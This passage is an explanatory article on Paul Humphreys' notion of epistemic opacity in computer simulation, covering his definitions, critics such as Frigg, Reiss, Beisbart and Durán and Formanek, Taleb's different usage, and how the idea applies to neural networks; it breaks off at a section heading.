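# Epistemic opacity: Paul Humphreys on computations no human can survey

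## What did Humphreys mean by epistemic opacity?

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who relies on it if they do not fully know its inner steps. The term comes from Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a British philosopher who took his doctorate at Stanford in 1976 and taught at the University of Virginia from 1978. He also wrote on probability and emergence, but he used this term in his work on computer simulation. A computer simulation follows a modelled system through time by solving the model's equations or applying its rules step by step. A weather model, for example, starts from the state of the atmosphere at one moment, calculates the state a little later, and repeats the process from there. Scientists usually use simulations when they cannot solve the equations with pencil and paper. Producing a forecast this way takes far more calculations than anybody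 could read.

### The definitions

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared computational methods with scientific instruments, because computers extend what people can do with mathematics as telescopes extend what they can observe. He called many simulations epistemically opaque because most of the steps from the initial state to the final one are "not open to direct inspection and verification". This remark describes simulations and does not yet define opacity in general. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) begins its close reading of the idea with this passage.

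The general definition followed when Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, answered two critics. (The article went online in November 2008 and into print in 2009, the year by which philosophers cite it.) He now distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense. Slightly reworded, they are:

- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t.
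- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Under this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and an agent. A book's binding, for example, is opaque to most readers but not to the binder. The weaker notion is therefore easy to satisfy, since nearly every piece of technology is opaque to nearly everyone. A reader put roughly this complaint to the philosopher Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, asking whether cars, televisions and refrigerators counted too. Schliesser answered that it depends on circumstances, because the notion is relative to the responsible agent. The condition of responsibility is Schliesser's; Humphreys requires only that the agent can know things. Humphreys also often leaves out the agent and describes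 opacity as a feature of computational science in general. When no agent is specified, Beisbart suggests reading "opacity" as opacity to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability.

The weaker definition is relative to a time, so a process that is opaque to someone now may not be opaque later. A student who is lost in a proof in October may follow every line by December. The stronger definition doesn't mention time, because whatever X's nature rules out is ruled out permanently. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, distinguishes an agent's state of knowledge, which can improve, from the agent's capacities, which he assumes to be fixed. On his reading, essential opacity is a special case of ordinary opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) treats it as a different kind of opacity, because the obstacle is insurmountable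 for every agent of the same nature. These readings disagree less than they seem to. San Pedro García is logically right, since whatever is essentially opaque to X is opaque to X at every moment. But the two kinds of opacity still differ in practice, because study or a better-trained colleague can overcome ordinary opacity but not essential opacity.

Both definitions concern knowledge, but Humphreys does not say what knowing an element involves. Beisbart lists some candidates: knowing that the step exists, what it is for, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. Humphreys' own gloss, that no human can "examine and justify" every element of the computation, fits the last of these best. He also leaves open which elements are relevant, saying only that this depends on the kind of process. In one of his examples, one mathematician regards a step in a proof as part of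 the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. Later philosophers have strongly challenged him on the question of relevance.

Humphreys's stronger definition calls a simulation essentially opaque to a person X when X cannot know all of its relevant elements. Write E for the set of these elements and K(X, e) for "X knows e". The definition says that K(X, e) cannot hold for every e in E together, which is weaker than saying that there is some e in E for which K(X, e) cannot hold. Most of the steps in a simulation are additions and multiplications that a schoolchild could check, and a run can be essentially opaque even if each of its steps, taken alone, is transparent.

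Suppose a machine performs 10^12 operations a second and runs for an hour, taking 3.6 × 10^15 steps. A person who checked one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 114 million years to check them all. In eighty years, they would cover only about the first 2.5 milliseconds of the machine's run. No training could make a person fast enough to check every step. In this sense, human nature, meaning here the human lifespan and the speed of human thought, sets the limit.

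### The dispute with Frigg and Reiss

Humphreys needed the definition for an argument about whether simulation raises new philosophical problems. Frigg and Reiss (2009), in *The philosophy of simulation*, had said that it raises "few if any". They discussed four claims from the literature: that simulations create a kind of parallel world for experiments, that they require a new theory of knowledge, that they require a new account of how models relate to things, and that simulating is a distinct kind of activity between theory and experiment. They replied to each that ordinary models, experiments or thought experiments already have the feature in question.

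Frigg and Reiss argue that computer simulations raise two questions about knowledge, neither of them new to philosophy. The first is whether the computer's output is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which they consider a purely mathematical question. The second is whether the equations describe the real system properly, which arises just as much for a model solved by hand. They concede that errors can be harder to locate in a computed model. If a hand-solved model disagrees with the data, the fault must lie in its assumptions, barring a slip in the working. With a computed model, the fault may also lie in the algorithm, and the scientist may have no way to test the two separately. They regard this as a new setting for an old puzzle, named the Duhem problem after the physicist Pierre Duhem, in which a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions is to blame.

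Humphreys replied that he had never believed in the parallel worlds and that talk of simulation lying "in between" theory and experiment was best taken as metaphor. He also agreed that work on models could help philosophers understand simulation. But he thought his critics had missed that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Locke, Berkeley, Hume and Reid wrote about human knowledge, as did Kant, Quine and Kuhn in their own ways. They could all assume that humans do both the knowing and the reasoning. Humphreys thought that machines were now the better epistemic authority in a growing number of sciences.

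This led him to ask how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he called the anthropocentric predicament. It resembles the older problem of knowing the world from a merely human standpoint, but he insisted that the two differ. People made their traditional theories and pictures of the world to suit human minds. The designers of a simulation also have to suit the machine, so the representation they produce is a compromise between what the computer can process and what a person can read.

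The severity of the predicament depends on how much of science machines do. Humphreys distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people deal with a science that machines carry out at least in part, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it. A philosopher can ignore human cognitive limits in the automated scenario, but not in the hybrid one, where somebody has to interpret the output. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting but limited his discussion to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. Opacity arises in the hybrid scenario. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) notes that Humphreys treats opacity as a consequence of the predicament, whereas his critic Julian Newman treats it as a condition for it.

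Humphreys listed opacity as one of four connected issues. Another is application, which means bringing a theory into contact with data. On the traditional picture, a scientist deduces a prediction from axioms, and anyone can inspect the deduction. A simulation replaces the deduction with a long series of discrete calculations on a physical device, so the steps no one has surveyed are the ones that connect theory to evidence. The symbols in the equations still stand for the same angles and momenta, and Frigg and Reiss took this to show that nothing changes here. Humphreys did not deny the premise, but his point was that a person can know what every symbol stands for and still have no way to check how the machine got from the equations to the result.

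The remaining two issues are the time a simulation takes to run and the difference between what is possible in practice and in principle. Humphreys counts code as a simulation only while it is running, and running takes time. A weather model that needed a million years to produce tomorrow's forecast would be useless for prediction, however sound its mathematics. Frigg and Reiss had written that nobody would lose anything if a future computer could calculate all the states "in no time at all", because what matters is the time label attached to each state and not the time spent computing it. They are right about the labels, and Humphreys agreed that the computation need not match the pace of the real process. But he called the instantaneous computer a philosophical fantasy. He said the same of the philosopher Manfred Stöckler's remark that people could, in principle, work out anything in a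 simulation without computers. Opacity disappears if scientists are assumed to have unlimited speed, but that assumption doesn't describe real scientists.

This emphasis on practice is slightly at odds with the word "essential". Humphreys' definition is about what is impossible, but his evidence is that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce the computations. The two are consistent only if "impossible" means impossible for creatures with roughly the human speed and lifespan. That is evidently what he meant, and it is a weaker claim than logical impossibility.

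Humphreys dated the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods on electronic computers and the engineer John Mauchly suggested using the ENIAC machine for difference equations as well as routine arithmetic. Monte Carlo methods use random sampling to calculate a quantity. For instance, one can estimate pi by scattering points at random over a square and counting how many land inside a circle drawn in it. Physicists used some of these calculations even though no one could follow them in practice (Crooked Timber blog, 2026).

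### Agent-based models and Weinberg's tape

In 2009 Humphreys illustrated opacity with agent-based models, which he thought his 2004 book had said too little about. In such a model, the programmer gives each individual local rules and lets them interact, with no overall equation governing the system. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, the individuals are squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a preference about its neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even mild preferences for similar neighbours led to fully segregated boards. Humphreys named four common features of these models: large-scale patterns emerge from the run, they would not appear without it, scientists need new terms to describe them, and the details of the process that produces them are inaccessible to those scientists.

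Humphreys also mentions in a footnote that the first versions of Schelling's models were done by hand. A model can therefore produce surprising patterns from local rules even when somebody moves every piece and sees every step. So the opacity of the modern versions must come from the number of steps and the speed at which the machine takes them, not from the model being agent-based.

Humphreys quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg to show why new descriptions are needed. Weinberg wrote in 1987 that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would yield only "a mountain of computer tape", and he asked how anyone would find the turbulence, entropy or temperature in it. The passage supports a different point from the definition of opacity. The tape is too long to read, but even a being that had read all of it, and so knew every molecular step, might still lack the concept of temperature.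 Either the large-scale description is itself one of the "relevant elements", or a process can be transparent in Humphreys' sense to somebody who does not understand what it shows.

### Would better mathematics remove the opacity?

Frigg and Reiss imagined a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. With the hinge locked, it is an ordinary pendulum whose equation of motion has a solution that one can write down, but with the hinge free there is no such solution and a computer must approximate one. Now suppose a mathematician defines a new class of functions, as easy to write as sines, and shows that one of them solves the hinged case. Frigg and Reiss said this would advance mathematics, but nobody would have to rethink how the model relates to the world.

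Humphreys disagreed. He argued that with an analytic solution, that is, an explicit formula, the opacity of the relation between model and application "would disappear". This is an effective reply to his critics, but it means he cannot attribute the opacity entirely to human nature, because a discovery in mathematics could remove it while human nature stayed the same.

San Pedro works the point through with a simple pendulum of length L under gravity g, where θ is the angle from the vertical. Its equation of motion is

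d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

and he treats it as a case for numerical methods. For small swings sin θ is very nearly θ. Putting θ in its place gives d²θ/dt² + (g/L) θ = 0, whose solution, for a pendulum released from rest at the angle θ₀, is

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t).

A program that advances the pendulum by a thousandth of a second at a time needs 3.6 million updates to simulate an hour. The formula needs only one evaluation, and a student can check its derivation in a few minutes. San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily always opaque to humans, and that the degree of opacity depends on scientists' practices as well as their nature.

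His example is stronger than he makes it, because the simple pendulum's full equation, which covers swings of any size, also has an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions, developed in the nineteenth century. So what Frigg and Reiss imagine for the hinged pendulum has in effect already happened for the simple one. Whether a problem counts as analytically solvable depends partly on which functions mathematicians have named, tabulated and got used to.

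San Pedro considers the reply that the expert knowledge behind a simplification may itself be opaque, in which case the expert has only moved the opacity, not removed it. This is hard to believe of the small-swing formula, since textbooks present the approximation together with its justification. It is much more plausible for the rules of thumb that climate modellers use to represent clouds.

A better answer on Humphreys' behalf is that his definitions apply to processes. A new formula supplies a different, short process that answers the same question, but the original computer run, with its millions of updates, remains just as hard to survey. A particular run can therefore be essentially opaque, given human nature, while whether a whole science has to rely on such runs depends on the methods it has. Humphreys partly concedes this when he says that computational methods are unavoidable "during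 our era" and compares them with Ptolemy's apparatus for computing planetary orbits, which astronomers later gave up. The concession does little to weaken his position on most large simulations, because no formula is in sight for them.

Two other critics deny that opacity should be explained by human nature. Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, argues that any opacity in simulations comes from developers' failure to follow good software engineering practice, which would manage human error and keep the program maintainable. Well-organised code helps a reader see what each part is for, but it does not enable anyone to survey 3.6 × 10^15 steps. Newman's remedy therefore removes the opacity only if the relevant elements are the parts of the program rather than the single operations. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and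 argues that in some cases the opacity neither arises from the agent's limits nor responds to changes in them. If he is right, the phrase about X's nature covers only some cases of epistemic opacity.

### Machines and the division of labour

Long before computers, people relied on processes that no single person knew in full, such as large scientific collaborations. Humphreys saw the parallel but dismissed it in one sentence, saying that the sources of opacity in computational science are "very different", and did not explain the difference there.

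Schliesser, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, gives reasons to take the parallel more seriously. He thinks the idea is older than Humphreys and finds it in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith writes that the number of people who had some part in producing a common labourer's coat and tools "exceeds all computation". The theologian William Paley used the same phrase in 1802 about the contrivances in nature. Smith's more famous pin factory differs because much of the work happens under one roof, where an overseer can watch each step.

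The case closest to computing comes from Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating engines, who wrote in 1832 about Gaspard de Prony's mathematical tables. Prony produced the tables during the French Revolution by dividing the arithmetic among many human computers. Each needed to understand only a small step, while a mathematician at the top could survey the whole. According to Schliesser, Babbage modelled his engine on this arrangement, so that it carried out its steps without understanding but an educated person could in principle check every one. Schliesser gives this as part of the reason opacity was not a central theme in the history of computing from the start.

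These examples show that divided labour and machinery are each sometimes opaque and sometimes not, and that Humphreys' definitions alone do not distinguish divided labour from machinery. Nobody knows all the steps behind the labourer's coat, and if Smith was right nobody could, so under a literal reading of the definition, the coat trade of 1776 was essentially opaque to everyone in it.

Humphreys can still argue that the coat and a large simulation are opaque for different reasons. Somebody performed each step in making the coat and could be asked about it. The shepherd knew the shearing and the weaver knew the loom, so the knowledge existed but was scattered. A reader of Schliesser's 2026 post made a similar point about bureaucracies, to which Schliesser extends the notion of opacity. The reader's point, which Schliesser liked, was that a sovereign can send an auditor afterwards to find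 out why an office reached its decision, even if the witnesses forget or lie. In a large simulation, by contrast, nobody ever knew most of the individual steps.

If the checking were divided up in Prony's manner, eight billion people, each checking one step a second, would get through the hour-long run described earlier in a little over five days. The obstacle would be organisation as much as human nature. For an hour-long run on a machine a million times faster, at 10^18 operations a second, the same workforce would need about 14,000 years. Humphreys' claim about groups is therefore true of some computations and not of others, depending on the speed of the machine. It was less secure for the computers of the 1940s than for those of 2009.

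In scientific practice, the two sources mix. Humphreys mentions research teams that must delegate much authority to programmers, and models that their owners have to extend around large pieces of old code. A physicist who doesn't know what such a piece does is in the position of Smith's labourer, and can sometimes learn by finding the programmer who wrote it. But the programmer knows no more than the physicist about the 3.6 × 10^15 steps of the run.

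## How do other definitions of opacity differ, including Taleb's?

Humphreys left open which elements of a process are relevant. Later philosophers have answered that question differently, and they disagree about which processes count as opaque.

### Which steps are relevant?

A simulation has no single natural division into steps. Beisbart points out that, at the coarsest level, the whole run is one computation that gives an approximate solution to some equations. At a finer level, each step calculates a quantity such as a position or a velocity at one moment. Finer still, each step is a call to a function built into the programming language, and below that, a single addition.

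He thinks Humphreys faces a dilemma over the size of the steps. If the steps are large, such as solving the equations for one moment, they clearly matter to the result, but they are few and scientists can read their results in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If the steps are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and if many are irrelevant, the simulation may again not be opaque. Humphreys encouraged this doubt when he wrote in 2004 that ignoring some details can increase understanding. The agent's own interests can't determine what is relevant either, because a process would then become transparent to anyone who did not care how it worked.

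Neither half of the dilemma is decisive. A computation can have many large steps. The climate model that Beisbart uses as his example can trace 400 years in half-hour steps, about seven million in all. Every single addition is also relevant if the question is whether the result is correct, because one wrong digit can spread to everything the machine computes from it. But this defence requires saying what the elements have to be relevant to, and Humphreys did not.

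### Opacity as a failure to survey

Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust*, answer that the elements have to be relevant to justification. They treat the computation as an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, and the relevant elements are the steps of that argument. They also replace Humphreys' word "know" with two conditions, access and surveying. A person may lack access to the steps because the machine produces and discards them too quickly, or because her memory cannot hold them. Even with full access, she may be unable to check them all. Slightly reworded, their definition is:

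- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X, at t, does not have access to and cannot survey all of the steps of the justification.

They call a justification surveyable if it is finite and someone can check it in a finite time. Taken literally, this would make every simulation that eventually stops surveyable, since even 3.6 × 10^15 is a finite number. They add, however, that the limit depends on the agent, so for humans it is what a person can do with human time and mental capacities.

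Their example of a transparent process is a program, written in machine code, that only prints "hello world". A programmer who understands the machine's basic circuits can justify every step of its execution. She doesn't need to examine the steps inside each half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, because she already knows how half-adders work and may treat the result as justified. How finely an agent must divide the process therefore depends on what she already knows.

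Beisbart takes this view to mean that a simulation is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. He agrees that it escapes his dilemma, because the whole run is too long to check no matter how it is divided. But he thinks Durán and Formanek overlooked that checking the argument shows only that the result follows from the model's assumptions and starting state, not that the model fits the world. Some simulations, such as one of particles under a modified law of gravity, don't describe any real system.

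### The four-colour proof

Durán and Formanek took the idea of surveying from the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who wrote in 1979 about the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that the proof begins by assuming that some maps need five colours and taking the smallest of them. Appel and Haken then construct a set of configurations, at least one of which must appear in any such map, and show that each is reducible, which means that it cannot occur in the smallest one. This contradiction shows that no map needs five colours. Alfred Kempe had tried the same strategy in 1879 with four cases, but his proof failed. Appel and Haken needed 1,834 cases and over a month of computing time,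 according to Duede and Davey (2024) in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. He accepted that the four-colour proof was convincing and could be written in a formal language, but he denied that anyone could survey it. In his view, mathematicians who believed the theorem were also trusting carefully written programs, whose reliability they could know only from experience. He therefore concluded that an experiment had filled a gap in the proof.

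The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, using a computer to do so. He also accused Tymoczko of confusing a proof with how it is checked. In a passage that Secco and Pereira quote, Teller says that a good mathematician's proof does not become a different kind of thing because Teller himself cannot follow it, and that the same holds for a proof by computer. Some people also doubted work done by hand. According to Appel, when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

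Teller's point about proofs is sound, but it helps less with simulations. A run can't establish its own correctness, yet if surveying with a computer's help counts as surveying, scientists could claim to have surveyed a simulation just by running it. A second program, written independently, would be a real check, but nobody would have surveyed that program either.

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives a different reply to Tymoczko, which Duede and Davey defend. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma may rely on it without first testing her memory. Burge thinks that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning. They understood the procedure well enough to say, in principle, which case the machine was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent, so in their sense a computation can be transparent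 even though nobody can survey it. A simulation that one physicist wrote from scratch might meet this standard, but one built around old code that nobody on the team understands would not.

The word "survey" is ambiguous. Secco and Pereira find that Tymoczko sometimes uses it to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying it line by line. They borrow the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. A student who agrees with every line of a proof but doesn't see why it works has only local surveyability. Durán and Formanek base their definition on local surveyability.

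### Can good software avoid opacity?

Newman, who blames opacity on poor software engineering, accepts that nobody can check every possible path through a large program. He considers such a check unnecessary if the developers have divided the program into manageable parts, because they can then find and correct errors part by part. He mainly argues against a claim about climate models by the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. They argue that when such a model disagrees with the data, nobody can locate the fault, because the model's parts interact continually, it contains improvised code that nobody fully understands, and it retains hard-to-change features from older models. They conclude that the model can only be judged as a whole. Newman regards these problems as avoidable failures of practice.

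He cites a study by Li and colleagues of a large, long-lived software system. Correcting a defect that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes as correcting a defect in one component, and the multi-component defects were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. He also uses the engineering idea of technical debt, that shortcuts taken early to get a program working lead to more errors and maintenance later. This is good evidence that careful design makes errors easier to find.

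Durán and Formanek reply that good software engineering creates opacity of its own. Programmers practise information hiding, which means writing each part of a program so that its users can ignore details that matter only at a lower level. Someone working at the higher level may then be unable to relate the program to what the physical machine is doing.

As it stands, the reply is weak, since a programmer who wants to know a hidden detail can usually open the part and look. It also seems inconsistent with their own "hello world" example. If a programmer may take a half-adder as known, Newman can ask why she may not take a well-tested module as known too. The best answer is that a person can test a half-adder completely, because it has only four possible inputs and checking them all takes a minute. A module that calculates cloud cover has far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so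 even a careful team relies on a sample.

### Susan checks every step

Beisbart has two objections to defining opacity as a failure to survey. One is that this definition merely restates a familiar problem of verification, the task of testing whether a program solves its model's equations correctly. Modellers have long known that they cannot do this by hand, so they test their programs on problems whose solutions they already know. This objection is weak, since a definition can describe something familiar.

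His other, more serious objection is that someone could survey a whole computation and still not understand why it came out as it did. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked every one. She knows that a variable v was greater than 1 at some step, and that at the step before, v was greater than 0.8 and two other variables were each greater than 0.1. But she may not grasp that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong in a particular way.

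If Susan can perform 3.6 × 10^15 operations, she can presumably repeat them with one value changed and find out what would have happened. The example therefore works only if she cannot do new calculations, perhaps because she spent an immensely long life checking this one run. With that restriction, the example shows that someone can check a result without understanding it. Bassler draws the same distinction in mathematics.

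### The sea-level example

Beisbart therefore starts again from the ordinary meaning of the word. Something is opaque if it tends to resist people's attempts to know and understand it. He prefers to speak of a tendency, or disposition, because a person may be ignorant of something that is easy to find out, and because a definition in terms of impossibility would mean that nobody could ever overcome opacity. Reworded, his definition has two parts:

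- An application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, in the default setting, find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose.
- A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

In the default setting, the scientists have built the simulation, know its model and variables, and have just run it for the first time. Opacity then comes in degrees. San Pedro also argues that opacity comes in degrees, but he stays closer to Humphreys and holds that the degree depends on what a particular agent knows. For an essentially opaque process, the agent's nature sets a minimum degree of opacity.

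Beisbart applies his definition to HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office. In 2000, Gregory and Lowe reported that the model predicted a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. An explanation of why the model gave this figure could describe the electrical processes in the hardware, or all the computations, but either would be far too long for anyone to know. It could also stay at the level of the model. A scientist would then have to know the starting state, the laws by which the modelled atmosphere and ocean change, and that the program solves the equations well enough. The starting state and the laws are easy to know, and verification often gives good reason to trust the program. So scientists can know why the figure arose, but this knowledge is rather thin, because they know only that the model's assumptions lead to 0.44 metres and rely on the computer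 for the number itself.

Understanding is harder, because Beisbart follows the philosopher Alison Hills in holding that a person who understands why something happened can also reason about similar cases. A scientist would have to be able to say how the 0.44 metres would change if the model represented clouds differently, or what changes to the cloud scheme would give 0.32 metres. Nobody can work this out by solving the equations with pencil and paper, and working through the computations or the hardware is no easier. By this standard HadCM3 is very opaque.

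One objection is that climate scientists can change the cloud scheme and run the model again, as they regularly do. Beisbart replies that a run takes a lot of computing time, and an inference that needs so much is still difficult. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, the 110 years of the sea-level prediction would take about 220 days on one such processor. He accepts that scientists can train their judgement by running a model many times and studying pictures of the results, but he notes that this also takes a lot of computing time and usually teaches them only the direction of a change, not its size.

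Beisbart's appeal to computing time has the odd consequence that a faster machine can make a model less opaque. If a future machine ran HadCM3 in a second, scientists could try hundreds of cloud schemes in an afternoon. For Humphreys, faster machines make the problem worse, because they perform more steps that nobody can survey. Beisbart could insist that only what people can work out without the machine counts as their understanding. He finds this plausible but leaves the question open, since he already allows scientists to use the machine for verification.

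The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows that a process can be surveyable but hard to understand. It takes place on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three comes alive, and every other square is dead in the next round. These rules are easy to learn, but Beisbart points out that it is very hard to understand how the outcomes arise. One pattern of five live squares, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 rounds before it settles into stable and repeating shapes. A patient person could check every round on squared paper, so the process is surveyable, but she would still have trouble explaining why the pattern took that long to settle.

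*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also separates opacity caused by the number of computational steps from a modeller's uncertainty about why a simulation works, which may have other causes. Which definition is better depends on what one wants to know. A scientist who asks whether 0.44 metres follows from the model needs a way to check the run without surveying every step. If she wants to improve the cloud scheme, even a perfect check would not tell her what to change.

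### Taleb's epistemic opacity

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, uses the same term for something else. A "Black Swan" is his name for a rare event with an extreme impact that people can explain only afterwards. Taleb (2007), in *The Black Swan*, writes that history is opaque because people see the events but not the "generator" that produces them, much as diners see the food but not the kitchen. He adds a "triplet of opacity", three faults in how people think about history:

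- They believe they understand a world that is more complicated or random than they realise.
- They assess events only afterwards, when history looks more orderly than it was.
- They overvalue factual information, and learned people are handicapped, particularly when they impose neat categories.

In the glossary of *The Black Swan*, Taleb uses "epistemic opacity" for the idea that randomness results from incomplete information. He thinks nobody can, in practice, tell such randomness apart from true physical randomness. His notion depends on the observer, as Humphreys' does. In a footnote to the prologue of a later edition, "On the Plumage of Birds", he writes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

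Two examples show how Humphreys' and Taleb's uses of the term differ. A laboratory could record every step of an hour-long simulation and publish the complete log, along with the program and the starting values. The run would still be essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense, because no human could live long enough to check it. The second example is a short program that uses simple arithmetic to produce a hundred random-looking numbers from a secret starting number, or seed. An outsider cannot guess the next number and may as well call it random, which is opacity in Taleb's sense. In Humphreys' terms, the program is opaque to the outsider but not essentially opaque, because anyone who learns the seed can work out all hundred numbers by hand.

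## Are neural networks opaque in the same way?

Humphreys wrote his definitions for simulations, in which scientists choose the equations or rules and decide what the variables stand for. A neural network is a different kind of program, made of layers of simple units. A typical unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is above zero. People choose the number of layers and how the units connect, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights.

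Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on examples that come with the right answers, measures the error, or loss, L, and changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. The computer then repeats the step with other examples, often many thousands of times.

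### A network small enough to survey

The following network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output are two "hidden" units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Both hidden units are easy to interpret, since h₁ counts the inputs that are 1 and h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are. A reader who has worked through the four rows has surveyed the whole network and also understands it.

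A second network produces the same outputs from different hidden units. Let h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), and the output be h₁ + h₂. Here h₁ stands for "x without y" and h₂ for "y without x". So the outputs do not determine what the hidden units stand for, and two training runs from different random weights can produce different internal arrangements.

Suppose a language model has 10^11 weights. It produces text in fragments of about a word, and each fragment takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. That makes about 2 × 10^11 steps per fragment, which one person checking a step a second would need over 6,000 years to check. The computation is therefore essentially opaque to any individual in Humphreys' sense, for the same reason that a large simulation is. It is a milder case, since the hour-long simulation described earlier took 18,000 times as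 many steps, and eight billion people could in theory check one fragment's steps in 25 seconds.

### Internal states without evident meaning

Networks have another problem that most simulations lack. In a weather model, a given number is the air pressure at a certain place and time, because a programmer made it so. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the number in the four-thousandth unit of a network's twentieth layer. If such internal states stand for something, but in a form that people cannot interpret, the network is representationally opaque. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) put the phrase in the title of *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, an essay on the cultural and economic effects of very large data sets. (This is Rafael Alvarado, not the Alvarado who criticised Humphreys' definition in 2021.)

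Humphreys applied the idea to neural networks in papers from 2020 and 2021, which Ratti (2026) discusses in detail in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Humphreys granted that people build the hardware, the software and the architecture, but he argued that the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. He called these representations implicit and distributed. People can identify what an implicit representation refers to only by further inference or by transforming it into another form. A distributed representation is spread over many units. By contrast, h₁ in the first small network above is simply a count.

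Ratti gives the example of a psychiatrist who helps build a conventional model of brain scans. The psychiatrist may choose cortical thickness as an input, and colleagues can discuss whether that choice was sensible. A convolutional network instead constructs its own features by passing a small grid of weights over the image and computing a weighted sum at each position. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to tell whether the resulting features correspond to anything a psychiatrist would recognise.

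Humphreys' 2009 definition may already cover this problem, depending on which elements of the process are relevant. Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that developers are often the first to ask for explanations, even though they usually have access to every weight. They must therefore lack something else, such as knowledge of the higher-level representations the network has learned. Zednik proposes that an element is relevant if a person can cite it to explain another element or the output, and that different people need different elements. In a system that assesses loan applications, for example, a bank teller needs to know what the income field means, while an engineer needs to know what happens between the input fields and the risk score.

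This proposal fills the gap Humphreys left, and it makes meanings relevant wherever they help to explain an output. It also makes opacity depend partly on a person's purposes, a view Beisbart had rejected. Zednik can answer that a person's indifference does not make a process transparent, since the person must still be able to explain something.

### Knowing the steps and knowing the algorithm

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that a person might know about a program:

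- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data.

Creel argues that a program can have any of these without the others. When cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's equipment, nobody can find the error by reading the code. Cosmologists knew what their two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to calculate, but discovered coding errors only when they compared their results.

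Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a process becomes transparent when people can break it down into acceptable steps. Creel replies that this does not guarantee functional transparency, for example in smaller neural networks. A person given the weights and an image could trace the response of every unit and predict how the network will classify the image. She might still not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each unit contributed. This resembles Beisbart's case of Susan, a super-scientist who checks every step of a simulation without understanding its result, except that an ordinary person could trace the smaller network.

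Creel also notes that a machine-learning system contains two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Developers generally know only the first. In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge drew a related distinction between how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Suppose a network sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by relying on non-medical information in the image, an error that Ratti describes as a shortcut. A doctor could read a full record of how the weights changed during training and still not know that the network was using the shortcut.

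### Is size the whole explanation?

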